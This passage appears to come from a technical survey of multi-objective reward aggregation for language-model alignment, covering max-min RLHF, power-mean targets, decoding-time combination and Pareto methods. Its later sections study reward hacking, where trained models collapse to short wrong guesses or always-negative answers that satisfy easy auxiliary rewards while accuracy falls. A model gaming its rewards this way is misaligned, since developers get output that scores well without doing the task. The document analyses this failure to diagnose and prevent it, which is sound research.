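Combining first satisfies Harsanyi's standard even with the worst-objective rule. Always choosing A, always choosing C and tossing a coin between them all score 1, so combining first doesn't reward a fair procedure. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the related limit that an objective that combines first gives a model no incentive to vary its answers when several are equally good. Averaging first rewards the coin toss, which scores 5, while always choosing A scores 1. But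 it also ranks the toss above B, which scores 4, although B is the only choice that never leaves a group with 1.

A preference for lotteries can look unstable. In an example from Mark Machina (1989), a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child. The child who loses asks for another toss, since the mother still seems to prefer tossing to choosing. Machina answers that the children have already had their chance, so her preference can reasonably depend on what has happened. The philosopher John Broome instead counts unfairness as part of the outcome, so losing a fair toss differs from being passed over. This would reconcile Diamond's intuition with Harsanyi's standard, but an ordinary reward model scores only the prompt and the response, which don't record how the response was chosen.

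Kota Saito's 2013 model of social preferences gives some weight to averaging first and some to combining first. With the worst-objective rule and equal weight on each, B scores 4, the coin toss 3 and always choosing A 1. This ranking fits the common intuition that a fair lottery is better than favouritism but worse than an acceptable compromise. The coin toss overtakes B only if averaging first gets more than three-quarters of the weight, and how much weight a fair chance deserves is a moral question.

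The dispute matters less when a model answers the same groups thousands of times, because each group's average reward then comes close to its expected reward. It matters more for one-off decisions, where a group that loses may never get another chance.

### Which order alignment papers use

*MaxMin-RLHF* averages each group's reward over prompts and responses, then maximises the lowest of these averages, minus a KL penalty. Its objective therefore doesn't require any single response, or even the responses to any single prompt, to be acceptable to every group. In the paper's small experiment, one group preferred positive film reviews and the other preferred short ones. A review can be both, so the trained model could satisfy both groups without alternating between them. On questions where no response satisfies everyone, the same objective could favour a model that alternates between groups.

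Xiong and Singh first combine rewards before averaging, then switch to combining them after. They introduce the power mean as a formula for r(x, y), the combined reward of one response to one prompt. In the problem their algorithm solves, they instead apply it to average rewards, each with the KL penalty subtracted. They describe the new formulation as an "alternative metric" for language model performance, but with p below 1 the two formulations can have different optimal policies. With A, B and C, no KL penalty and p = 0, B scores highest under the first and the even mix of A and C scores highest under the second.

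The change also affects Xiong and Singh's experiments. One baseline is trained on the combined rewards of each response, but they score every method by the distance between its average rewards and a target defined by a power mean. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, that distance was 0.015 for their method and 1.314 for the baseline. The baseline was trained for a different goal from the one they measured, and it was also at a disadvantage because they replaced its negative rewards with zero, which can leave training without a useful gradient. The comparison shows that their method is better at balancing average rewards, but it provides no evidence about which method produces more balanced individual responses.

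### What the order means for training

Combining the rewards before averaging gives each response a single score, which a trainer can use as an ordinary reward in the usual RLHF pipeline. Without a KL penalty, always giving the highest-scoring response to each prompt is optimal, so the policy does not need to randomise.

If the trainer averages first, the value of a response depends on what else the policy does. Giving C more often helps a policy that always gives A, because its average for the second reward is low, but harms a policy that already gives C too often. Kim, Suh and colleagues therefore optimise the probabilities of all the responses together. With Nash welfare, the best policy has to randomise, giving A and C half the time each and never B. This policy also maximises an equally weighted sum, whereas always giving B maximises no weighted sum.

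A KL penalty reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, β = 1, and the trainer uses the worst-objective rule. Combining the rewards before averaging leads to a policy that gives B about 91% of the time. Averaging first leads to the same policy as an equally weighted sum, which gives B about 16% of the time.

The two objectives can give similar values when they are estimated from small samples. Suppose a trainer estimates the lowest average reward of the even mix from batches of two responses. Half the batches contain one A and one C and score 5, while the other half contain two copies of the same response and score 1. The average estimate is 3, although the true value is 5. With batches of one, the estimate is always 1, the same as the result of combining first. Kim, Suh and colleagues point out this bias and restructure their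 objective to avoid it.

Even combining rewards before averaging is no longer simple when rewards arrive in several steps, such as the turns of a conversation, and the trainer cares about each conversation's total rewards. The best action can then depend on past rewards, even if the agent's situation is otherwise identical. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the worst-objective rule, in which an agent chooses between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If its earlier rewards total (3, 3), it should choose (4, 4), which brings the lower total to 7 rather than 3. If they total (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5), which brings the lower total to 5 rather than 4.

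The Bellman equation, on which many reinforcement learning algorithms rely, assumes that an agent can evaluate future rewards separately from past ones. This assumption fails when each objective's rewards are totalled first and then combined with a nonlinear function such as the minimum. Kim, Suh and colleagues restore the separation by adding the running totals to the agent's description of its situation. They then reward each step by how much it changes the combined score, so the step rewards add up to the final score. A language model usually has the earlier conversation in its input, so it can in principle adapt to what has already happened, but the training rewards must still reflect the running totals.

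## Training a language model on a non-linear aggregate

Researchers have trained language models on non-linear aggregates in three main ways. The first combines each response's scores into a single reward before averaging across responses. The second averages each objective's reward separately and repeatedly trains on whichever average is lowest. The third also uses separate averages, but steers them towards a target by solving a series of weighted-sum problems.

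### The aggregate as the reward

In the direct approach, the developer fixes p and the weights, then uses the power mean to combine each response's scores into one reward. A standard algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the model on that reward. PPO makes responses more likely if they score better than expected and limits how far the model moves in one update. The difference between a response's score and its expected score is called the advantage. *APPA* notes that the reward enters PPO only through the advantage, so a developer can use a combined reward without changing anything else.

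The developer has to train the model again after every change to p or the weights, which is the main objection that Xiong and Singh raise to this approach. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as for a weighted sum, with probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where R(y) is now the combined score. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equally often: A, which scores (9, 1), B, which scores (4, 4), and C, which scores (1, 9). With β = 1 and equal weights, the best policy gives B 16% of the time at p = 1, 33% at p = 0.5, and 58% at p = 0, so each of these values of p needs a separately trained model.

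Weighted sums escape the problem, because a developer can train one model per reward and combine the models' predictions afterwards. The same trick fails for power means. A trained policy reveals the reward it was trained on only up to a constant for each prompt:

r_i(y) = β · log(π_i(y)/π₀(y)) + constant.

Adding a constant to a reward can change how a power mean ranks responses because it shifts the reward's zero point, whereas a weighted sum keeps the same ranking because every response's score rises by the same amount.

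Kim, Moondra and colleagues limit the number of runs by training a small portfolio of policies in advance. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe building such a portfolio as a parallel effort to their own work on avoiding retraining.

Power means also require positive rewards, but reward models often give negative ones. Replacing negative rewards with zero keeps the formula defined but discards how negative they were. At p = 0.5 with equal weights, responses scoring (−3, 4) and (−0.1, 4) both become (0, 4) and get a combined reward of 1, so the model isn't rewarded for improving from the first to the second. With this replacement, at p = 0 or below, any response with one negative score gets a combined reward of zero, however good its other scores are. If most of a model's early responses are like that, PPO has almost no reward differences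 to learn from. Adding a constant to every reward avoids this but changes the effect of a given p.

Taking the lowest reward of each response works with negative rewards, but it may be a poor way to help the worst-off group. *APPA* compared PPO on the lowest reward with a method that adapts the groups' weights during training. The lowest-reward version served the worst-off group less well, though it did well on a fairness index, which can be high when every group does equally badly.

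### Training on the group that is worst off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) introduced the approach that later methods working with averages follow. Its method first finds the groups, then runs a training loop with two steps.

The developer starts with comparisons from many users and doesn't know which group each user belongs to. The clustering method starts with one reward model per group, assigns each user to the model that gives their choices the highest probability, retrains each model on the users assigned to it, and repeats. Suppose a user made two comparisons, and one model gave the choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 while the other gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The user is assigned to the first model, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 is more than 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models to data with hidden groups. The developer must choose the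 number of groups.

The training loop then alternates between these steps:

1. Estimate the average reward of each group under the current policy and pick the group with the lowest.
2. Update the policy with PPO on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the model gives A 90% of the time and C 10%, so the first group averages 8.2 and the second 1.8. The second group is worse off, so the update makes C more likely. If each update moves the share of A by 15 percentage points, the share falls from 90% to 75%, then 60%, then 45%. At 45%, the first group is worse off, so the next update raises the share back to 60%. The share then keeps moving between 45% and 60%. Smaller updates would keep it closer to 50%, where the two groups' averages are equal.

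The larger of the paper's experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the users, following prompts that described each group's taste. There were three pairs of groups, with 30 training users from each group. The clustering sorted every user correctly after its fourth iteration. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing each trained model with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts. The baselines used a single reward model, trained on data in which one group outnumbered the other by various ratios. The win rates, in per cent for the two groups of each pair, were:

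| Pair | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Second | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The smaller group gains between 10 and 15 points over the 10:1 baseline. But the max-min model learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 baseline is the closer comparison, and the average gain over it is about 3 points. A win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of up to 7 points. The max-min model led for all six groups, which is some evidence of a real advantage, though the six results aren't independent because they share prompts and models.

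It is also unclear how much the min step contributed. The 10:1 baseline failed at reward modeling, before aggregation could matter. On the first pair, the single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70% at 1:1 to 42% at 10:1. Using separate reward models might have fixed most of that without the min step. The baselines don't include an equally weighted sum of the two learned group rewards, which would settle the question.

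### When the worst-off group is small

Separate reward models are less reliable for small groups, which supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, call max-min the de facto framework for fairness between groups with diverse preferences, and show that it performs worse when the worst-off group is a small minority. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group with a hundredth of the data has about ten times the error. Max-min training may therefore pick the right group but optimize a poor estimate of its preferences.

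Their remedy keeps the max-min objective and changes the reward model. All groups share a layer that learns common traits from the whole dataset, and each group has its own weights on those traits. They tested it by training GPT-2 to write film reviews. The majority liked short reviews, and the minority liked short, positive ones. With a 1% minority, the minority's average score was 0.590 with separate reward models and 0.687 with the shared layer. With a 20% minority, the scores were 0.673 and 0.725. A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808, so estimation error still lowered scores considerably even with the shared layer.

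The results on school mathematics problems were mixed. There the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted long, Socratic explanations.

| Minority share | Separate reward models | Shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Once the minority supplied 15% of the data, separate reward models did better, perhaps because the groups had less in common than the shared layer requires. The separate models also did better at 1% than at 5%, which is hard to explain by the amount of data alone. The reported errors, about 0.003, are far too small to explain this difference, so training probably varies more than these errors indicate.

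Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate how much extra data the max-min rule requires to identify the worst-off group. When the groups are well separated, this amount grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how far the worst-off group differs from the next, so halving Δ multiplies the extra data by 16. However, one step of the proof is doubtful because it identifies the worst-off group as the one whose ideal policy is the most varied. Shifting the arbitrary zero of one group's reward can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

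### Weights in place of switches

Giving every group a weight and gradually shifting weight towards groups with low average rewards is less abrupt than training on one group at a time. The justification is that the lowest reward equals the lowest weighted sum over all non-negative weights that sum to 1. One common update multiplies each weight by exp(−η · average reward), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For two equally weighted groups with average rewards of 8.2 and 1.8, and η = 0.1, the new weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. The policy then trains on the weighted sum before the next weight update.

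Qiu and colleagues analyse alternating updates of policy and weights for the shortfall rule. They prove that the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times the data. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and a language model has far too many for the bound to be useful in practice.

The same idea works without a reward model. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of alignment methods, describes a group-robust form of direct preference optimisation that moves weight towards the groups with the highest loss. The survey reports that this method narrowed the gap in loss between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. But as with the shortfall rule, a high loss may only reflect disagreement within a group, which extra weight can't fix.

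### Aiming at a target

Xiong and Singh handle any power mean with p at most 1, including the minimum, by turning it into a target. The trainer chooses p, the weights and a level c. The *target set* W contains every reward vector whose power mean is at least c:

W = {z : z_i ≥ 0 for all i, and M_p(z) ≥ c}.

Because the power mean is concave for these values of p, W is convex. The goal is to bring the policy's average reward vector, with the KL penalty subtracted from each entry, as close as possible to W in straight-line distance. Each round of the method has three steps:

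1. Average the reward vectors of the policies found so far, and find the point of W nearest to that average. This point is the average's *projection* onto W.
2. Take the direction from the average to its projection and rescale its entries to add up to 1. These are the next weights.
3. Find the policy with the highest weighted sum for those weights, and add its reward vector to the average.

The only step that involves the language model is an ordinary weighted-sum problem. The non-linear rule affects only the projection, a small calculation with one number per reward.

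Suppose a model can give A, C or D, or mix them, where D scores (6, 6). The trainer uses the worst-objective rule with c = 6 and no KL penalty, so W contains every vector with both rewards at 6 or more. The projection raises any reward below 6 to 6. The trainer starts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which on their own would lead to A and a second reward of 1.

| Round | Weights | Best response | Average so far | Projection |
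|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | A | (9, 1) | (9, 6) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | C | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | D | (5.33, 5.33) | (6, 6) |

After the first round, only the second reward is short, so it gets all the weight and the next policy overshoots to C. By the third round, both rewards are equally short, and equal weights select D. Every later round also selects D, and the average rises to 5.71 after seven rounds as the first two rounds count for less. These are the averages for a policy that picks a round at random for each prompt and answers as that round's policy would.

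With the geometric mean instead of the minimum, the projection of (9, 1) is about (9.95, 3.62), and the next weights are 0.27 and 0.73. These weights are less extreme because raising the first reward still raises the geometric mean. They equal the geometric mean's implicit weights at the projection, since the shortest line to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle. The method therefore replaces the trainer's guess at the exchange rate with a series of implicit weights, each computed from the rewards the policies have achieved so far.

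### How fast it converges, and to what

The basic guarantee goes back to David Blackwell's 1956 work on games with vector payoffs. Suppose some attainable reward vector lies in W. The policy from step 3 then goes at least as far in the chosen direction as the projection does, so adding it can't pull the average away from W by much. If R is the largest distance between any policy's reward vector and a projection, and d_t is the distance to W after t rounds, the algebra gives

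(t + 1)² · d²_{t+1} ≤ t² · d²_t + R².

Adding this up over T rounds gives d_T ≤ R/√T. In the worst case, halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. In the example above, the distance shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

This bound assumes that the trainer solves every weighted sum exactly and knows the average rewards. Xiong and Singh also analyse learning from preference data, where the rewards have to be estimated. They prove that the regret, which is the total error accumulated over the rounds, grows sublinearly, so the average error per round tends to zero.

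Minimising the distance to W is equivalent to maximising the power mean only if c equals the best attainable level. If c is too low, the method accepts any policy inside W. If c is too high, the attainable point nearest to W may not maximise the power mean. Suppose the model can mix only A and a response scoring (1, 5). The highest attainable value of the lower average reward is 3.67, reached by giving A a third of the time. With c = 3.67, the method approaches that policy. With c = 9, the attainable point nearest to W is (5.8, 2.6), where the lower reward is more than a point below 3.67. A trainer can try several levels of c, which takes little compute if each weighted sum is quick to solve.

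### Solving the weighted sums without training

A weighted sum would normally need a training run of its own, and seven rounds would need seven. The KL penalty makes a shortcut possible. If π_i is the best policy for reward i alone, raising each of these policies to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ ∝ π₀(y) · exp[(w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β],

which is the best policy for the weighted sum. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, built a method on this fact called multi-objective decoding (MOD). A developer trains one model per reward, once, and combines their predictions while generating text.

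In the running example, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives A, B and C equally often, the best policy for the first reward gives A 99.3% of the time and B 0.7%. The best policy for the second reward has the same split between C and B. The equally weighted product of the two policies gives B 16% of the time, the same as training on the equally weighted sum of the rewards. Tossing a coin to choose between the two policies would give B only 0.7% of the time.

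The shortcut is fragile in this example because the share of B depends on small probabilities, 0.7% for B itself and 0.03% for each model's least likely response. Training includes few such responses, so the models' estimates of these probabilities are the most likely to be wrong.

Multiplying the models' probabilities over all possible responses is infeasible, so MOD makes a further approximation and multiplies their next-token probabilities instead. Suppose each of two models begins its answer with "Yes" half the time and "Well" half the time. After "Yes" they write the same sentence. After "Well" each usually writes a different continuation, to which the other gives a probability of 1%. The exact product begins with "Well" only 17% of the time, because no continuation of "Well" is likely under both models. Sampling from the token-by-token product begins with "Well" 50% of the time, because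 the models differ only in what they write after that word.

Shi and colleagues use greedy decoding, picking the highest-scoring token at every step instead of sampling. They acknowledge that this leaves no sampling policy whose KL divergence from the reference model they could measure. The theory behind the projection method subtracts that divergence, so its guarantee is only a rule of thumb under greedy decoding.

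MOD seems to trade off rewards reasonably well. With equal weights on Llama-2-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups, which average the models' parameters. Compared with models trained separately on each weighted sum, its trade-offs were generally better on Reddit summaries but worse between harmlessness and humour. Rewarded soups take less compute to run because they produce one model, while MOD has to run every model for every token. But soups need models with the same architecture and starting point, while MOD only needs models that split text into the same tokens.

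The projection method is attractive because its compute-heavy step, training the single-objective models, doesn't depend on p, the weights or c. A developer can change any of these and repeat the rounds with the same models, and each round only requires generating and scoring some responses.

### What the projection experiments measured

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama-2-7B with seven rounds and 100 samples, using MOD to solve the weighted sums. They scored each method by its distance to the target set, so lower is better. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness and p = 0.5, the projection method scored 0.015. The linear baselines were MOD and rewarded soups with fixed weights; the better of the two scored 0.078 and the worse 0.103. The direct baseline, which was trained on the combined rewards of each response, scored 1.314. These figures come from the February 2025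 preprint of the paper, which was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

On the harmlessness and humour pair, several results were nearly tied with plain MOD, and a max-min baseline reached a higher minimum reward than the projection method (1.146 against 1.097).

The comparison with the linear baselines is less informative than it looks, because the methods are compared on distance to the target and only the projection method uses that distance to choose its weights. It updates them every round to reduce the distance, while the linear baselines use the stated weights. A fairer test would run plain MOD with seven different weightings, the same number the projection method uses, and keep the one closest to the target. With two rewards, an evenly spaced grid of weightings might do just as well as the projection method. The projection method should gain an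 advantage as the number of rewards grows, because a grid with seven steps per weight quickly becomes very large, while the projection still gives one direction per round.

Sampling error could also explain the difference between 0.015 and 0.078, since an average of 100 scores with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard error of 0.1. Only the gap to the direct baseline is clearly too large to be sampling error. The experiments do show that the method runs on a real language model and gets close to its target without retraining, which was the practical claim.

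### Methods that combine gradients

Several later methods drop the aggregate and instead look for a parameter change that improves every reward at once. The classical method, multiple-gradient descent, finds non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients as short as possible. A small step along this sum improves every objective unless the sum is zero, in which case no small step does and the policy is called *Pareto stationary*. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* builds on this approach.

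Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation when a model has billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this with a method called PAMA, which compares advantages instead. A response has one advantage per reward, and PAMA replaces the negative ones with zero. The shortest weighted sum of these clipped advantages is the smallest one, because a weighted average of non-negative numbers is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest. PAMA uses this as the combined advantage, so it applies the worst-objective rule to improvements over the current policy rather than to the rewards themselves.

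Suppose a policy gives response A, which scores (9, 1), 90% of the time and response C, which scores (1, 9), 10% of the time. Its average scores are 8.2 and 1.8, so A has advantages of 0.8 and −0.8, and C has −7.2 and 7.2. Applied response by response, PAMA clips the negative advantages to zero and uses each response's smallest advantage. That is zero for both A and C, so neither becomes more likely and the policy stays lopsided. The worst-objective rule would have moved it to an even mix. If a response scoring (9, 3) became available, PAMA would favour it because it beats both averages.

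He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. This result doesn't determine which trade-off the model ends up with, and it may not hold over many prompts, because the proof treats the policy as if it were a single probability. Suppose a model trades harmlessness for helpfulness at different rates on medical and legal questions, as in the fungibility argument. It could become more harmless without becoming less helpful by changing both kinds of answer. But each change alone is worse on one reward, so its smallest clipped advantage is zero and PAMA does not train the model to make it.

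He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a weighted sum and with an approximate form of multiple-gradient descent. When they trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, PAMA scored highest on both rewards, with 2.32 for sentiment against 1.62 for the weighted sum, and 1.42 for length against 1.23. The results were different with Llama-2-7B.

| Reward | PAMA | Weighted sum | Multiple-gradient descent |
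|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| Length | 3.14 | 5.35 | 9.08 |

PAMA had the highest harmlessness reward but the lowest length reward, so it didn't dominate either baseline. These Llama results come from a single random seed. Unlike the baselines, PAMA also discards negative advantages, which may stabilise training whatever the weights. Testing a weighted sum with the same clipping would have shown how much of the difference in results comes from the clipping.

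*OrthAlign* (ICLR 2026) addresses conflicts between preferences by splitting the space of possible parameter changes into orthogonal subspaces, so that an update for one preference interferes less with what the model has learned for another. This may help a model get closer to the Pareto front, but a developer still has to decide which point on the front to aim for.

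## Whether non-linear rules stop easy rewards from crowding out hard ones

Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. A language model can learn to write short answers in the required format within a few dozen training steps, while getting better at mathematics takes far longer. If a developer trains the model on the sum of these rewards, it may earn the easy ones and get worse at mathematics, even though every reward measures something the developer wants.

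Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded easy rewards crowding out a harder one over five training steps. They trained a model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the required format and keeping to a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The responses became much shorter, and wrong answers that satisfied the other two rewards soon dominated.

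*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar failure in a search agent. The reward added correctness and a bonus for basing answers on the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for excess searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. At step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% since step 500. Training broke down at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case the limit was cutting answers off, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

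### A bad objective or a training trap

A collapse like this can have two causes. The collapsed policy may have the highest weighted sum, in which case the developer chose the wrong objective. Or training may have failed to find a policy with a higher sum.

In Yuan and colleagues' run, a short wrong answer could earn 2 points, while a correct answer that also met the format and length requirements earned 3. So on problems the model can solve, meeting all three objectives earns more than the shortcut, even when the rewards are summed. The model gets stuck on short guesses partly because of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Once most responses are short guesses, few groups contain a correct answer, so the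 model has few examples from which to learn correctness.

On hard problems, the shortcut may be the best policy under the sum. A long attempt sometimes hits the token limit before it finishes, and so gets neither the format nor the length reward. If long attempts finish 80% of the time, they earn an average of 1.6 points from format and length, compared with 2 for a short guess. They need to be right at least 40% of the time to make up the difference.

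With equal weights, accuracy after training depended heavily on the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.9% on three mathematics benchmarks before this training. After training on the equal sum, it averaged 37.5% with GRPO and 54.3% with PPO. It averaged 52.5% with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately within the group before combining them. The equal sum alone therefore does not explain most of the accuracy lost with GRPO.

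### Arithmetic and geometric means in molecule design

The molecule-editing experiments by Gao and colleagues are the most direct test of replacing the sum with a non-linear rule. The geometric mean beat the arithmetic mean in these experiments. The full comparison also includes GDPO and the starting model, which had already learned the task from examples. Similarity measures how closely the edited molecule resembles the original, from 0 to 1.

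| Training | Rule | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO | Geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GDPO | Arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO | Soft minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |

The arithmetic mean made the model worse, while both non-linear rules improved it. With GDPO, the soft minimum combined the advantages for each property, measured relative to the group's average. These advantages can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean.

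Several features of this experiment limit what it implies for alignment. The all-or-nothing measure of success favors the non-linear rules. Gao and colleagues also did not test the arithmetic mean on scores converted to a common scale. The required improvement is 1.0 for one property and 0.1 for most of the others, so an average of unconverted values may mostly reflect a few properties. Differences in scale can't fully explain the arithmetic mean's poor results, though, because it did even worse with GDPO, which puts the properties on a common scale within each group.

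Gao and colleagues attribute the result to non-convex regions of the Pareto front, though they don't measure its shape. Such regions would matter here because two molecules that each fail on one property don't make a useful drug. The models also had two advantages that other training runs may lack. They already succeeded on a third of the tasks, and most of the properties vary continuously, so a near miss can score higher than a larger one.

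### Why symmetric rules favour the easy reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that a large class of rules leads training to the easy reward. Their mathematical model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three kinds of response:

- An empty response earns neither reward.
- An easy response always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability η it earns the primary reward too.
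- A serious attempt earns both rewards with the same probability η. When it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise nothing.

A rule f combines the two rewards of each response. It is symmetric if swapping the rewards doesn't change the result. The theorem also assumes that one success beats none, f(0, 1) > f(0, 0), and that two are at least as good as one. The average combined reward of an easy response then exceeds that of a serious attempt by

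(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)).

An easy response and a serious attempt have the same probability, η, of earning both rewards. Otherwise, an easy response always earns one reward, while a serious attempt earns one only with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, a serious attempt is correct 91% of the time and an easy response 10%, but an equally weighted sum scores the easy response higher, at 0.55 to 0.505.

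Li and colleagues prove that, whenever η and ρ are below 1, GRPO's average update eventually leads from any starting policy to one that always gives easy responses. That policy has the highest combined reward in their model, so training isn't getting stuck. The problem is the reward rule, which treats either kind of success as equally good.

The theorem assumes that one success scores higher than none, which is true of power means only when p is positive. With equal weights and 0/1 rewards, a response with one success out of two scores (1/2)^(1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.1. Lowering p does little in practice to stop easy rewards from crowding out hard ones. If no response in a group earns both rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a single success the same advantage whether it scores 0.5 or 0.001.

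When p is zero or below, a single zero makes the power mean zero, so one success is worth no more than none and the theorem doesn't apply. With 0/1 rewards, the geometric mean, harmonic mean, product and minimum all give 1 if every objective succeeds and 0 otherwise. The choice among negative values of p therefore makes no difference unless the rewards are graded.

Smoothing the minimum can bring the problem back. With μ = 0.1, the soft minimum is about −0.07 for no successes and almost exactly 0 for one, so the theorem applies again. Li and colleagues also tested a rule that adds the logarithm of a sigmoid of each reward, which other researchers had designed to act like a logical "and". With two 0/1 rewards, each success raises the total by the same amount, so after GRPO's standardisation the rule is identical to the plain sum. Training runs with this rule collapsed in the same way.

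### The price of rewarding only joint success

The theorem does not apply to rules that give no reward for a single success, but these rules also provide no training signal until one response meets every objective. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 0.3% of Li and colleagues' mathematics problems both correctly and briefly. At least 97% of eight-response groups would contain no such answer and so provide no training signal. For correctness alone, the figure would be about two-thirds. Adding objectives makes this worse. If five independent objectives are each met half the time, 3% of responses meet all five, and 78% of groups of eight contain no such response.

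Li and colleagues tested the minimum on two auxiliary rewards. One was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed and rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The results below are pass@4 scores for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of held-out problems for which at least one of four responses was correct. TAG is the remedy the paper proposes.

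| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B | Brief, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the minimum did no better than the sum, and both led to bare guesses about nine tokens long. Guessing wasn't the best policy even as measured by the minimum, since 20.5% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and brief, against 33.2% for the model trained with TAG. The minimum probably led to guessing because it gives a long correct answer no reward. The model therefore isn't rewarded for learning to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later, while a bare guess is occasionally right.

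With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can be 1 only on problems whose correct answer is negative. The 4B model ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time, perhaps because only negative answers earned any reward in training. The 1.7B model didn't do this, but it learned less than when it was trained on correctness alone.

Results with two Llama models were mixed. When the minimum combined correctness with the negative-answer reward, pass@4 fell to 0.083 and 0.235, compared with more than 0.92 when correctness was the only reward. With the brevity reward, both models learned to reason within the limit and kept accuracy at 55% to 62%. The sum did equally well on the 8B model, but accuracy fell below 30% on the 3B model. Both models could solve about half of their problems before training, which probably made it easier to find responses that earned both rewards.

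PAMA, which rewards a response only if it beats the current average on every objective, may have the same lack of signal. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented PAMA to train Qwen3-8B for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, the model trained with PAMA reached 36% accuracy with responses of more than 1,900 tokens, while models trained with three fixed weighted sums all reached about 83% with fewer than 900.

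Those sums also show that crowding out isn't inevitable, since the model didn't sacrifice accuracy even when it had only a quarter of the weight. This may be because, in Li and colleagues' formula, ρ is close to 1 when a serious attempt nearly always succeeds, so the easy response has almost no advantage.

### Fixed and changing weights

Putting more weight on the hard reward is the simplest remedy, but it is unreliable with GRPO. If none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are brief, the brief answers get an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. An auxiliary reward with a small weight therefore still has its full effect on problems the model can't yet solve.

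The results fit this explanation. With the brevity reward and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the 4B model collapsed to a policy with a weighted sum of 0.28. The TAG model's policy would have scored 0.46 with the same weights, so training missed a policy with a much higher weighted sum. With equal weights, the collapsed policy has the higher sum, at 0.60 compared with 0.57 for the TAG model's policy. In the mathematical model, if the division by the standard deviation is dropped, training with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 selects serious attempts whenever ρ is above 0.11. Li and colleagues tried this version of GRPO on language models only with equal weights, and it collapsed.

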